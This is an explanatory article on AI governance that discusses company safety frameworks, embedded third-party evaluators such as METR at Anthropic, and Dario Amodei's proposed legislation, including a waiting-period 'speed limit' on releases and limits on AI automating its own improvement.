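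Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for companies to improve their own risk management than for outsiders to hold them accountable. A law that enforces a company's own framework can't do much about that, because a regulator can only enforce the promises the company chose to make. Such a law does give companies more reason to keep their clear promises, though a public finding that they broke one probably deters companies this large more than a $1 million penalty does.

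### Embedded evaluators and the November proposals

In September 2026, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, encouraged similar steps across the industry.

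McCandlish distinguished these evaluators from METR's eleven-week assessment, which Anthropic had arranged earlier. An evaluator who works alongside the staff could fix some of that assessment's weaknesses. If they are present when a team argues about a test result, they can learn of the disagreement without having to know which document to ask for. They could also raise an objection before a release, when it is still useful.

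But better access doesn't automatically give evaluators more freedom to publish. If Anthropic keeps the right to redact anything that isn't public, an embedded evaluator might learn much more than METR did without being able to publish more. The terms on publication will matter at least as much as the access, especially if an evaluator and the company disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

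In his November essay, Amodei outlines legislation with five elements. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The fourth, a speed limit, would keep AI from completely taking over the work of improving itself, and the fifth would govern the overall pace of progress at the frontier.

He presents this as an early outline and describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures, which the company hopes to formalise over time, as first steps towards following it. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that belief.

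Anthropic can currently change its policy whenever it likes, and a company that accepts evaluators or delays may lose ground to one that doesn't. A law that applied to every frontier developer would deal with this problem in a way voluntary promises can't, because each company would lose less by holding back. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to write their own thresholds or go on enforcing the companies'. The first three elements could work either way, since an auditor can check a company against a demanding standard or against its own vague one.

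The speed limit comes closest to a fixed rule. As a waiting period, like the 14 days Anthropic has adopted, it would be much easier to check than a phrase like "acceptable risk", but someone would still have to know when the count began. The count could start when training ends, when the model passes its first safety tests, or when most employees can use it. According to Brinsa, METR found the last of these dates especially useful for placing unreleased models on a timeline, and could get it only from Anthropic. Outsiders who see only public launches couldn't tell whether a company had waited 90 days or none, so enforcing a speed limit would require embedded evaluators or inspectors with similar access.
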